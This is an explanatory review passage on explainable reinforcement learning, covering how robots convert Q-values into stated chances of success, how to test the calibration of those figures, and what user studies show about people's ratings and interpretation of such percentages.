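### When the riskier action gets the higher score

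The formula can also rank two actions in the wrong order. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent can choose between a risky action that succeeds immediately 90% of the time and a safe action that leads to certain success four steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky action has a Q-value of 0.9 and the safe action has a Q-value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The agent therefore takes the risky action, even though the safe one is more likely to succeed.

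If the user asks why the agent chose its action, the agent can reply that the action has a 97.7% chance of success, compared with 90.8% for the alternative. The user would then believe that the agent had made the safer choice, but the true chances are 90% for the chosen action and 100% for the alternative.

Longer delays make the reversal more extreme. At the same discount factor, certain success 20 steps later is worth 0.122, so the agent would choose a 13% chance of immediate success instead. The scores would be 55.7% for the gamble and 54.2% for the certain success. A discount factor of 0.99 would remove the reversal in the four-step example, because the safe action would then be worth 0.961. Whether an explanation misleads users in this way can therefore depend on the discount factor, a training setting they never see.

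In this example, even the true chances would not explain the agent's choice. If the agent said, "I chose this because it has a 90% chance of success, against 100% for the alternative," it would seem to have made a mistake. It chose the riskier action because its training rewards speed as well as success, and a chance of success leaves out speed. A fuller explanation would give both the chance and the timing, such as a 90% chance of success now against certain success after a longer wait.

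The introspection score agrees with the agent's preference but can misstate the chances of success, while a well-estimated learned success value gets the chances right but may contradict the preference. The two coincide when the agent tries only to maximize its chance of success, which requires a reward for success, no other rewards or penalties, and no discounting.

### Space Invaders and the drone

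The scores of about 68% that Ayala and colleagues reported for Space Invaders fit a largest single reward, R, of 30 points, while an R of 200 would give about 27%. A third possible value of R is 1, which would apply if the agents learned from clipped rewards. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the training algorithm, clips every reward to between −1 and 1 and limits predicted values to between −10 and 10. Ayala and colleagues used the recommended settings, and their average Q-values of about 7 fit within those limits but are small next to the 630 game points for destroying a single swarm. With an R of 1, the formula would give more than 140%, which the cut-off would reduce to 100% for every action.

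The stated chance for the same agents could therefore be 27%, 68% or 100%, depending on R. Changing R shifts all six scores equally, so the gap of about one percentage point between the highest and lowest stays the same unless the cut-off removes it. That gap depends only on the ratio of the Q-values, and the largest Q-value was just 4% above the smallest.

It is also unclear what the agents would have a 68% chance of doing, since a Q-value of 7 describes a stream of future points. All nine agents learned to destroy the swarm, so if success means clearing one swarm, 68% may well be too low. To test the figure, the designers would have to name an event and a deadline, such as clearing the current swarm before losing the next life, and then count how often it happened.

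The drone's endless task also lacks a clear definition of success. The version with a time limit has one, but the scores don't seem to measure the chance of success. Near the bottom-right corner, moving left scored 97% and moving right 88%. The drone covers a metre per move and has 150 moves to search its 40-metre square, so one wasted move should hardly change the chance that a drone that has learned the task finds the mailbox in time. The nine-point difference more likely reflects the reward lost by moving the wrong way.

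The flaw that Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge in their rescaling can be severe. Suppose the Q-values observed at one position range from −100 to −95 because the drone always fails. The rescaling gives an action valued at −95 a score of 100%. Because each position has its own scale, the best value observed in a corner where the drone always fails gets the same 100% as the best value observed next to the mailbox, so a user can't tell from the score whether the drone's position is good or bad.

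### The case for keeping the score

One defense of the introspection score is that users mostly want to know why the agent preferred one action to another. For positive Q-values, the score rises with the Q-value, so it keeps the agent's ranking, except that scores beyond the cut-offs become ties at 0% or 100%. The score also takes almost no computation, whereas the learned success value needs extra training and may rank the actions differently from the agent.

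*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies models that grade the steps of a language model's reasoning by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer. According to the paper, a program that only picks the best of several attempts needs only the right ranking, so any transformation that keeps the order will work, even if it ruins the calibration. Calibrated figures become necessary when people interpret the numbers, monitor a system for safety or decide how much effort to spend on a problem. The leading grading models at the time often overestimated the chance of success.

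A user who reads a robot's explanation interprets the number. The defence justifies a score out of ten labelled "how strongly the robot prefers this action", but not the words "chance of reaching the table". Cruz and colleagues themselves warn that a robot may give a poor explanation early in training, and that a user who finds it coherent may come to trust the robot without good reason.

### How to test calibration

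A proper test begins with a policy that no longer changes. The tester must first define success, including any time limit. The tester then picks a range of situations and actions, writes down the stated chance for each, makes the robot take the action and lets it continue as it normally would. After many runs, the tester groups the actions by stated chance and compares each group's average stated chance with the share of its runs that succeeded.

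The *expected calibration error* summarizes the result. It is the average gap between stated and observed chances, with larger groups counting for more:

error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average stated chance in group k − observed success rate in group k|,

where nₖ is the number of cases in group k and N is the total. Take an agent one step from the goal whose actions have true chances of 10%, 50% and 90% equally often, with failure worth 0. Its introspection scores would be 50%, 84.9% and 97.7%, and the expected calibration error would be about 27.5 percentage points.

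The precision of a stated chance depends on the number of runs behind it. If a robot succeeds 70 times in 100, its true chance could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Narrowing the range to three points either way takes about 900 runs. That is easy for a simulated robot with six rooms to cross, but laborious for a real arm that needs someone to put the objects back after each attempt.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration alone isn't enough. A robot that succeeds in 70% of its runs and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but the user learns nothing specific to the current run. The paper addresses this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The score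 is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the estimates separate likely successes from likely failures. The robot that always states 70% has a Brier score of 0.21. A robot that correctly states 95% in two thirds of its runs and 20% in the rest has the same overall success rate but a Brier score of about 0.085.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score to estimates that change during a run. They prove that the best possible estimate is the expected undiscounted total reward, where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The learned success value is meant to estimate this quantity, so that method has the right target even though its published accuracy was poor.

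### Better-calibrated robots

The same researchers tested their approach on four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They left the models unchanged and trained a separate predictor on runs labelled as successes or failures. The predictor learns step by step, as the learned success value does. They compared it with predictors that learn from the final outcome at every step. The new training method improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.097 for a model called π0 on simulated tasks that the predictor had not seen. On the same tasks with a related model, π0-FAST, it worsened the score for one type of predictor from 0.148 to 0.163.

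Results with a real Franka robot arm were more modest. The data covered 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs, so a predictor that always gave 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The best predictor scored 0.215 on unseen tasks. It was informative, but a user could not have relied heavily on its percentages for a new task.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also studied the probability that a model assigns to its own next action, which is easily mistaken for its chance of success. A robot arm moving through empty space may be equally likely to open or close its gripper because neither affects the task. Each action then has a probability of 50%, whatever the robot's chance of success. Raw action probabilities often predicted success less well than a constant guess, but a predictor trained on outcomes could extract useful information from them.

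Another approach is to take a score that isn't a probability and fit it to observed outcomes. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. The first is to train a small network on successful demonstrations to measure how unfamiliar the robot's situation is for the current stage of the task. Each training example comes with a random list of +1s and −1s, which the network tries to predict. When a situation occurs often, its random labels average out and the network's output is close to zero. The output is larger for rare situations, which have too few labels to average out.

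In the second stage, Huang and colleagues collect a small set of successful and failed runs and fit an S-shaped curve from the unfamiliarity score to the chance of success. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it needs little data. In simulation, the robot handed control to an expert when its estimated chance of success fell too low, and more tasks succeeded than without handover. The simulation tested one practical use of the estimate but didn't show that every percentage was accurate.

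The designers of the table robot could repair its introspection scores in the same way, by running the finished robot many times and replacing each score with the success rate observed at that score. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) develops a related correction for predicted rewards. It lists several reasons why such predictions can be informative and still have the wrong scale, including training that stopped early and data from a different policy or environment. The method groups situations by predicted value and checks whether, on average, the prediction matches the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the following state. If they don't match, the method adjusts the scale of the predictions without retraining the agent.

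They also show that this kind of adjustment cannot recover information the original number has lost. A Q-value of 0.656 can mean certain success four steps later or a 65.6% chance of success right now. Any formula that uses only the Q-value must give both actions the same percentage. If the two cases are equally common, the calibrated answer is 82.8%, which is right on average but about 17 points off in each case. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs something besides the Q-value, such as a separately learned success value.

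Contrastive replies also give a chance of success for an action the robot rejected, and this estimate needs a separate check. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues and Huang and colleagues test their estimates on actions the robots took. But when the table robot says that going right would have had a lower chance, its ordinary runs may contain little evidence for that estimate, because a well-trained robot may almost never go right. To check it, the tester has to send the robot through the right-hand door and count how often it reaches the table.

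## What non-experts say they prefer

Ayala and colleagues called for a user study in 2021, and Cruz and colleagues ran one the next year. They surveyed 228 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, asking them to rate explanations of robots' actions. Cruz and colleagues had earlier tried the table robot's explanations on a single user, but they reported no ratings and asked for larger tests with people who had no experience of machine learning.

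### Eight moves by four robots

The survey paid $2.50 and took about 12 minutes. The researchers excluded roughly a fifth of the participants for finishing in under five minutes, which left 183. Of these, 150 had no professional experience of machine learning. Participants also rated their own expertise from 0 (beginner) to 10 (expert). The researchers called the 84 who chose 0, 1 or 2 non-experts and the 22 who chose 8, 9 or 10 experts, which left 77 in neither group.

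Each participant saw eight moves, two by each of four robots. The robots were, in order, the grid-world agent from 2019 with its grid redrawn as an island, the simulated robot in the six rooms, the sorting arm, and a real humanoid robot filmed in a physical copy of the rooms. For each move, participants saw the situation before and after, read a question to the robot and its answer, and rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

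For each robot, one question asked why it had made its move and the other asked why it had not made a different one. The first received a standalone explanation, and the second received a contrastive one that compared the numbers for the two moves. A random draw for each move decided whether the answer gave Q-values or chances of success. When asked why it had gone right from the starting room, the simulated robot cited either a Q-value of 0.621 or "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table". In one contrastive explanation, the real robot said it had gone left because left had a 95.8% chance of success and right only 89.7%.

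### The ratings

The table gives average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely the individual ratings were spread.

| | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values, all answers | 1.94 (2.49) | 7.33 (2.06) |
| Q-values, standalone | 1.38 (2.15) | 7.41 (2.06) |
| Q-values, contrastive | 2.50 (2.68) | 7.26 (2.08) |
| Chances of success, all answers | 7.56 (2.80) | 8.36 (1.18) |
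| Chances of success, standalone | 7.25 (2.93) | 8.58 (1.16) |
| Chances of success, contrastive | 7.88 (2.63) | 8.15 (1.17) |

Non-experts rated success probabilities 5.62 points higher than Q-values, a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations, which is very large for an opinion survey. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a random rating of a success probability would be higher than a random rating of a Q-value about 93% of the time. For experts, the difference was 1.03 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

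The design may have widened the gap. The wording was drawn at random for each move, so almost every participant saw both versions. Someone who has just read that a robot had a 65.6% chance of success may judge a Q-value of 0.621 more harshly than someone who has seen only Q-values.

The 84 non-experts' ratings varied more for percentages (standard deviation 2.80) than for Q-values (2.49), although Cruz and colleagues write in their abstract that non-experts rated percentages with less variance. When experts and non-experts are combined, ratings of percentages do vary less, probably because the two groups largely agree about percentages, while their average ratings of Q-values differ by more than five points.

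The experts rated standalone Q-values slightly higher than contrastive ones. This is puzzling, because a specialist can do little with a Q-value such as −0.411 without the values of the other actions for comparison. Some of the experts may have overestimated their expertise, which nobody tested.

### What the significance tests compare

The researchers ran a t-test on each wording of each answer. A t-score gives the distance between an average and a reference value, measured in standard errors, where a standard error is the amount by which an average typically varies from sample to sample. The reference value here was 5, the average one would expect from people who click at random. These are the t-scores for participants of all levels of expertise:

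| Move explained | Kind of answer | Stated chance of success | t-score, Q-values | t-score, chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island, east | Standalone | 65.6% | −8.8 | 9.0 |
| Island, south | Contrastive | 73.6%, against 0% | −2.8 | 14.8 |
| Six rooms, right | Standalone | 89.7% | −7.6 | 12.8 |
| Six rooms, straight on | Contrastive | 100%, against 0% | −5.2 | 24.8 |
| Arm, right | Standalone | 55.1% | −6.5 | 9.5 |
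| Arm, grab an object | Contrastive | 60.8%, against 38.4% | −9.1 | 4.8 |
| Real robot, straight on | Standalone | 100% | −5.0 | 8.3 |
| Real robot, left | Contrastive | 95.8%, against 89.7% | −4.7 | 24.4 |

All 16 averages differ clearly from 5, so participants were not clicking at random. But none of these tests compares the two wordings with each other, which was the purpose of the study.

The figures in the table imply that the preference for percentages holds for all eight moves, at least among participants as a whole. In every row, the average for Q-values is below 5 and the average for percentages is above it, so the difference between the wordings is the sum of their distances from 5. The t-score for that difference must be at least as large as the smaller of the two t-scores in the row, ignoring the minus sign. The smallest in the table is 2.8, for going south on the island, and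 a t-score of about 2 is usually enough for significance.

The tests may include people the researchers meant to exclude. Readers can estimate how many ratings a test used from its t-score and p-value, and the published values are consistent with about 218 ratings per move rather than 183.

The survey results also contradict Cruz and colleagues' suggestion in the table-robot paper that either wording might make sense when the robot is one move from its goal. Two of the eight moves took a robot straight to the table, and participants rated the Q-value answer below the midpoint both times.

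### Standalone against contrastive

When explanations used chances of success, non-experts rated contrastive replies 0.63 points higher than standalone explanations, or about 0.23 standard deviations. Under the same bell-curve assumption, they would rate a contrastive reply higher only about 56 times in 100. Experts preferred standalone explanations by 0.43 points, or about 0.37 standard deviations.

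The researchers report no test of either difference. The 84 non-experts each rated four moves of each kind, about half of them with percentages, which makes roughly 168 ratings per kind. With that many ratings, 0.63 points is about two standard errors, at the edge of significance. This estimate is generous because it treats several ratings by one person as if they came from different people.

A larger difference would still be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of answer explained different moves. In the six rooms, the standalone explanation was for the robot's first move, and the contrastive reply was for its last, when it could choose between the table and an exit. With the real robot it was the other way round. The chosen move also had a higher stated chance in the contrastive reply for three of the four robots, and on average it was 82.6%, against 77.6% in the standalone explanations.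 If people simply like high percentages, this would have favoured the contrastive replies regardless of whether people value comparisons.

The t-scores show some sign of this. Among the contrastive replies with percentages, they rise with the chosen move's chance of success, from 4.8 at 60.8% to 24.8 at 100%. The standalone explanations show no such pattern, and four moves are too few to establish one. But the situation clearly mattered a great deal. The average rating was a little under half a standard deviation above the midpoint when the arm grabbed an object, and about 2.4 standard deviations above it when the simulated robot walked to the table. Replacing one of the four contrastive situations could have reversed the non-experts' preference.

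A fair comparison would explain the same move to both groups. Half the participants could read that the real robot went left because left had a 95.8% chance of success, and the other half could read the same sentence plus the 89.7% chance for right.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied contrastive answers from a different kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. BDI agents follow plans that a programmer has written, and they explain an action by listing the goals, beliefs and preferences behind it. In one example, an agent on its way to make coffee in the office kitchen is asked why it fetched its own staff card, and it gives six reasons. When asked why it did that instead of borrowing a colleague's card, it gives only two, that it had a card and that it prefers its own.

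Winikoff found some evidence that people prefer the contrastive answers, and that these answers increased trust, confidence in the system and the feeling of understanding it. However, a BDI agent's contrastive answer is shorter than its full one, because it leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the choice between the two actions. In the robot survey, the contrastive answer was longer, with two percentages instead of one. People might like the BDI agent's answer for being brief and the robot's for giving more information, so the two results don't necessarily support each other.

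### Percentages against a weak alternative

Q-values are a weak alternative to compare against, so the survey shows only that non-experts much prefer a number in familiar units. It doesn't show whether they would prefer a percentage to an ordinary reason, such as "this door leads towards the table", because no participant saw a reason of that kind.

The survey also gave every group an explanation, so it can't show that a percentage is better than no explanation. Winikoff made that comparison for BDI agents and found no clear benefit from explaining. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. For reinforcement-learning agents, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) collected satisfaction ratings in a study that included Q-value explanations and a group with no explanation.

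Participants in the robot survey also knew how each move had turned out before they read the answer. For example, telling them that the robot's last move had a 100% chance of reaching the table adds little when they already know it got there.

High ratings don't show that the percentages were right. To explain moving right, the arm gave a Q-value of 0.237 or a 55.1% chance of sorting all the objects. The introspection formula turns 0.237 into 44.9%, and the two percentages add up to 100, so 55.1% looks like the chance of failure, reported by mistake. Participants still rated the answer well above the midpoint. Even if 55.1% were correct, it would be a poor reason to move right, because grabbing an object from the same starting position had a 60.8% chance of success. An explanation that covers only the chosen action leaves out that better option.

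The island figures also have problems. Cruz's slides show that the 65.6% for going east and the 73.6% for going south are both for the same square of the original grid, but the survey presented them as chances from two different squares. It also gave the Q-value for going south as 0.181 instead of the original −0.181. Participants could not have noticed these errors, and an explanation can seem useful even if its number is wrong.

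### The planned follow-up

Cruz and colleagues explain that giving participants a task of their own would have made the survey much longer, which would have raised its cost, reduced the number of participants and made people impatient by the time they reached the last robots. They did not test participants' understanding or measure trust, which they describe as the ultimate goal of an explanation.

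They planned to fill these gaps with in-person studies of simulated and real robots. Those studies would compare chances of success with explanations based on features of the situation, and test mixtures of the two. They also wanted to replace the single rating with an established questionnaire and test participants' comprehension. Testing comprehension matters because people can be wrong about how well they understand an agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that how well participants said they understood did not track their accuracy.

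Later in 2022, Schroeter and colleagues cited the survey as evidence that non-experts find percentages more useful than Q-values. They added that no one had yet measured the effect on trust, and proposed a user study in a real-world setting. In the 2023 slides, Cruz concluded that non-experts generally respond well to such explanations.

The follow-up does not seem to have been published. The University of New South Wales's *Select Publications* list for Cruz has entries up to 2026, but no title matches the plan. The list, which is only a selection, includes a 2024 paper that applies introspection to a competitive scenario and a 2025 paper on human decision-making concepts for explainable reinforcement learning.

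### Ratings of robots' success rates

Newer ratings of success percentages come from a study of robots that were not trained by reinforcement learning. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose models that let a robot attempt many household tasks on request. Their percentages describe a whole task before the robot begins, so they help a user decide whether to let it try but don't explain individual actions, such as a left turn.

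The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept 101. Each participant considered 16 real tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door, and judged whether they would want the robot to do them at home. Each task came with up to four pieces of information. The robot's chance of success and its most likely way of failing were presented as its own estimates. The other two were its past success rate on a similar task and a way it had failed at that task. The 16 tasks covered every combination, including no information.

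At the end, 84% of participants agreed that the past success rate was useful, and 79% said the same of the robot's estimated chance of success. Fewer found descriptions of failures useful, with 71% agreeing for past failures and 63% for predicted ones. Participants were also more likely to say they had enough information when given any of the four than when given none, and the success rates had a larger effect than the failure descriptions. The 2022 survey lacked this comparison with giving no information, although the result is unsurprising because people given more information are likely to feel better informed.

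The amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in how comfortable people felt with the robot and how much they trusted it to do the task alone. The success rate explained about 26%, which makes sense because people should be warier of a robot that often fails. One participant said that estimates below 70% "felt iffy". In the 2022 survey, three of the eight chosen moves had stated chances below 70%, including the arm's grab, whose answer had the lowest t-score of all the percentages.

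After giving these judgments, participants watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, picked at random according to its real success rate. The researchers counted participants as predicting success if they had agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. Participants who saw the robot's estimated chance of success were right 61.9% of the time, significantly more often than those who did not. But someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, because that was the average success rate. The measure is rough, since it counts a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, but it gives little sign that the estimate was as helpful as the ratings suggest.

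These estimates were also unusually accurate, because they were measured success rates that the researchers presented as the robot's own forecasts. In their written answers, 31 participants preferred to rely on records of real runs and 30 on estimates, and 11 were openly sceptical of estimates. The 2022 survey called both counted successes and introspection scores a "probability", so its participants could not have distinguished between them.

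Sheidlower and colleagues also had 14 people watch a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university building. Most rated all four kinds of information useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly between kinds. When asked what else they would want to know, they mentioned the robot's speed, how much space it takes up and whether it would damage anything or hurt anyone when it failed. One participant worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, which would lower the success rate no more than leaving the can on the table.

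## What people make of a machine's stated chances

Participants in the 2022 survey rated stated chances but did not have to use them. Most experiments that require people to use such figures involve other kinds of machine, such as weather models and question-answering systems. An exception is *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, in which Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) gave students the failure probabilities of reinforcement-learning agents and asked questions about them.

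### A policy drawn as a graph

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) turns an agent's whole policy into a diagram. It starts with at most 500 recorded moves and groups similar states into a few boxes. Arrows between the boxes show which actions the agent takes and how often. Each box has a plain-English label built from phrases that the user supplies beforehand, such as "on the left slope" and "moving right quickly". More boxes make the diagram more accurate but harder to read, so CAPS balances the diagram's errors against its size.

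One of the test tasks is Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Each box in the diagram gives the number of time steps the agent still needs and its probability of failing. For example, when the car is high on the left slope and moving slowly left, the agent stops accelerating, with 47 steps to go and a 0% chance of failure. A neural network trained on about 100,000 examples estimates how likely the agent is to fail within a set number of further steps, and CAPS averages these estimates over all the states in a box.

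CAPS also uses the same two numbers in its counterfactual explanations. It first picks out the critical boxes, which are the 10% of boxes where the policy most strongly favours one action. It then forces the agent to take a different action there, lets it continue with its usual policy, and reports how many steps it needs and how likely it is to fail. The explanation is contrastive because it changes the action but keeps the situation the same. Unlike the table robot's contrastive percentages, it requires the agent to try the other action.

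### What the students got right

The researchers first tested the diagram on 163 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw a picture of the car, chose the matching box and predicted the car's next action. Some had a CAPS diagram, some had one of two earlier kinds of diagram without written labels, and some had no diagram.

| Diagram | Right box | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
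| Earlier kind, no pictures | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier kind, with pictures | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Only one of the 33 people without a diagram predicted the right action. That is far worse than guessing among three actions, probably because the right action, driving away from the goal, seems wrong. The CAPS diagram clearly helped, but neither question was about the chance of failure.

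In the second study, the researchers did ask about it. They sent a web tool to students from various disciplines at Wake Forest University, about three quarters of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it. Participants rated from 0 to 3 how confident they were that they understood the agent. They then saw the diagram and answered three questions about the number of steps the agent would need, its probability of failing from the start, and its action in a particular state. Next, they could pose up to three "what if" scenarios, and then they rated their confidence again. They did this for Mountain Car and for a simpler task, Gridworld.

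| | Gridworld (51 people) | Mountain Car (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of steps | 60.8% | 79.5% |
| Right failure probability | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Right action | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Confidence rose | 29.4% | 47.7% |
| Confidence fell | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Confidence unchanged | 51.0% | 34.1% |

Nearly all the students gave the right failure probability, but the number was printed in the diagram, so their answers don't show whether they knew what it meant or could act on it. Students did worse on the number of steps, and the researchers suspect this is because they counted squares in the picture of Gridworld instead of reading the diagram.

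The "what if" scenarios were closer to a real use of the figures. The tool showed what the agent would do in each scenario, and participants judged whether this was the best it could do. Those who thought it wasn't chose a reason from four options about steps and failure. Between 83% and 97% of these judgments were right, depending on the task and on whether the person's confidence had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Nobody made the same judgments without the figures, so the study can't show how much the figures helped.

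The abstract of Liu and colleagues' paper reports that 68.2% of users became more confident, but the tables put the share at 29.4% for Gridworld and 47.7% for Mountain Car. The 68.2% may be a mix-up, because it equals 30 out of 44, the share of Mountain Car participants who started at confidence level 2 or 3. Liu and colleagues also conclude that their tool works better for harder tasks, because confidence rose more often for Mountain Car, but this difference disappears when participants who started at the top of the scale, and so could not rise, are excluded. Among the rest, confidence rose for 15 of 20 in Gridworld and 21 of 28 in Mountain Car, which is 75% in each.

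A rise in confidence is welcome only if people also understand more. Participants answered the three questions only once, before they posed their scenarios, so the data don't show whether their accuracy also rose. The Mountain Car results are somewhat reassuring, because 20 of the 21 people who gained confidence had given the right number of steps, compared with 15 of the other 23.

### Causes against probabilities

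Even someone who reads a failure probability correctly may not find it a good explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, argues that people find causes more explanatory than probabilities or statistical relationships. Miller writes that "Probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood do. A statistical pattern satisfies people only when they are also told what causes the pattern.

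One of his examples is a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Being told that most students scored around 50% won't satisfy her. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason for her own mark would be better still. The objection to the table robot's "89.7% chance of reaching the table" is that it resembles the class average. It leaves out the door, the route and anything else that makes success likely.

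Miller also reviews experiments on how people choose between explanations. In one, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate ones. Lombrozo later gave participants the frequencies of the illnesses and made the combination more likely than the single cause. Many still chose the single cause, and switched only when the combination was much more likely.

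These experiments test whether people prefer the explanation that is most likely to be true. The robot's percentage differs because the probability is the content of the explanation. For that case, Miller relies mainly on examples such as the exam mark, which are persuasive but don't measure how people respond to an agent that gives its chance of success.

Cruz and colleagues could reply with their original argument for the percentage, that it relates an action to the goal. Miller's own review supports this argument, since it cites experiments in which people preferred the actor's goal as the explanation of an ordinary action.

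Another of Miller's examples helps show where this reply holds. If every ball in a bag is red, that explains why a red ball came out of the bag, but not why a particular ball is red. Similarly, a chance of success can explain why the robot went through the right-hand door, provided the robot chose the door for that reason, but not why the door so often leads to the table. The table robot chooses by Q-value, so its introspection score at least reflects the cause of the choice, while its learned success value does not.

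The reply also doesn't show that the number is necessary, since "I went right to get to the table" gives the same goal without a percentage. A percentage seems least useful after a failure. According to Miller, people prefer to hear about mechanisms when an action fails, because failures aren't intentional. A user whose robot has just walked off the floor will want to know what went wrong more than that the chance of it was 10.3%.

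### 73.6% of which attempts?

When a percentage for a single event is given without the set of cases it refers to, people interpret it in different ways. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with a forecast like this. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

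"A 73.6% probability of reaching the goal" is open to similar misreadings. The figure is the 2019 grid-world agent's success rate after taking that action during training, including early failures, but the sentence doesn't make this clear. A user could take it to mean that the agent succeeds in 73.6% of all its runs, or in 73.6% of future runs from this square. Someone might even think that the agent has covered 73.6% of the distance.

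Other systems count different attempts, so a 70% chance of success for one robot can mean something quite different from 70% for another. The failure probability in CAPS covers a fixed number of further steps and averages over every state in a box. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a wheeled robot bases its confidence on ten simulated drives from its current position, with all the obstacles it knows about. A drive counts as a success if it takes no more than 60 seconds. The robot runs the simulations again if its observations stop matching its predictions.

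One remedy is to say which attempts the chance refers to and give a count, such as "Of every 1,000 times I went down from here in training, I reached the goal 736 times." Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In experiments from 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solved far more probability problems correctly with counts than with percentages. Those problems required combining several figures, for example to work out how likely a patient with a positive test is to be ill. Understanding a single chance of success requires no such calculation, so the benefit here would come mostly from saying which attempts were counted.

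Sheidlower and colleagues used a similar wording in their study of household robots, telling participants that the robot estimated it could complete a task "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". They did not compare this wording with a percentage alone, so its effect is unknown. They did find a sign that people read fairly high percentages generously. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average estimated success rate was only about 76%, or about one failure in four attempts.

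### From a percentage to a decision

People also have to decide how much weight to give a percentage. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate percentages lead to different decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each loan, saw a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Everyone learned the real outcome after each case.

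Calibrating the models reduced the average gap between stated and actual chances from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated percentages about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and they trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated models about equally.

The researchers then tried changing the percentages to suit the people. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, holds that people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. In one version, a stated chance p has the weight

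w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a chance of 73.6% has a weight of about 63%. They therefore displayed probabilities adjusted with an approximate inverse of the formula. Participants' decisions followed these adjusted figures more closely than the calibrated ones in both experiments, although trust did not change.

A robot that used the formula to explain itself would display a true 73.6% chance as about 88.5%, and a user who counted its successes would find that figure too high. The result is also weaker than it seems. The adjustment pushes percentages towards 0% and 100%, and people's ratings may follow widely spread figures more closely simply because the differences are easier to notice. Close agreement with a model also doesn't mean that people make good decisions.

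Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's final accuracy. Exaggeration can help if people would otherwise ignore good advice, but would do harm if they already relied on the machine too much. Both studies concern predictions about a single question, so they apply to reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy.

### Robots that rate their own chances

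Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) offer a closer analogy in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. They asked 155 people on Mechanical Turk to get a simulated robot across a grid, with most of the map hidden at first. Participants could switch at any time between steering the robot and letting it drive itself. Debris threw the robot off course only when it drove itself, and craters ended the task. Participants lost five bonus points for failing, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for every move they steered, so they had a reason to rely on the robot when it was safe.

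The robot received rewards of 100 for the goal, −100 for a crater and −1 for each move. An algorithm calculated its policy from a complete model of the grid, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent would have had to learn the policy by trial and error. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers based these reports on 100 simulated runs, but gave some participants randomly chosen reports instead.

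Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. They also gave up more often when there was a report, so part of the improvement may have come from abandoning difficult tasks. Trust rose slightly with informed reports, but the difference was not significant. Whether the robot drove well affected trust much more, by about one standard deviation.

People did more of the steering themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, as the designers intended. But they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so a random "very good" could lead someone to let the robot drive when it was likely to fail.

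Even the informed reports could be wrong about the robot in front of the user. In half of the design, the robots chose a random action about every second move. According to the paper's description, the simulations used the original policy without these random moves, so the reports would have overstated those robots' chances of success. The problem of "which attempts?" would therefore have affected what people did.

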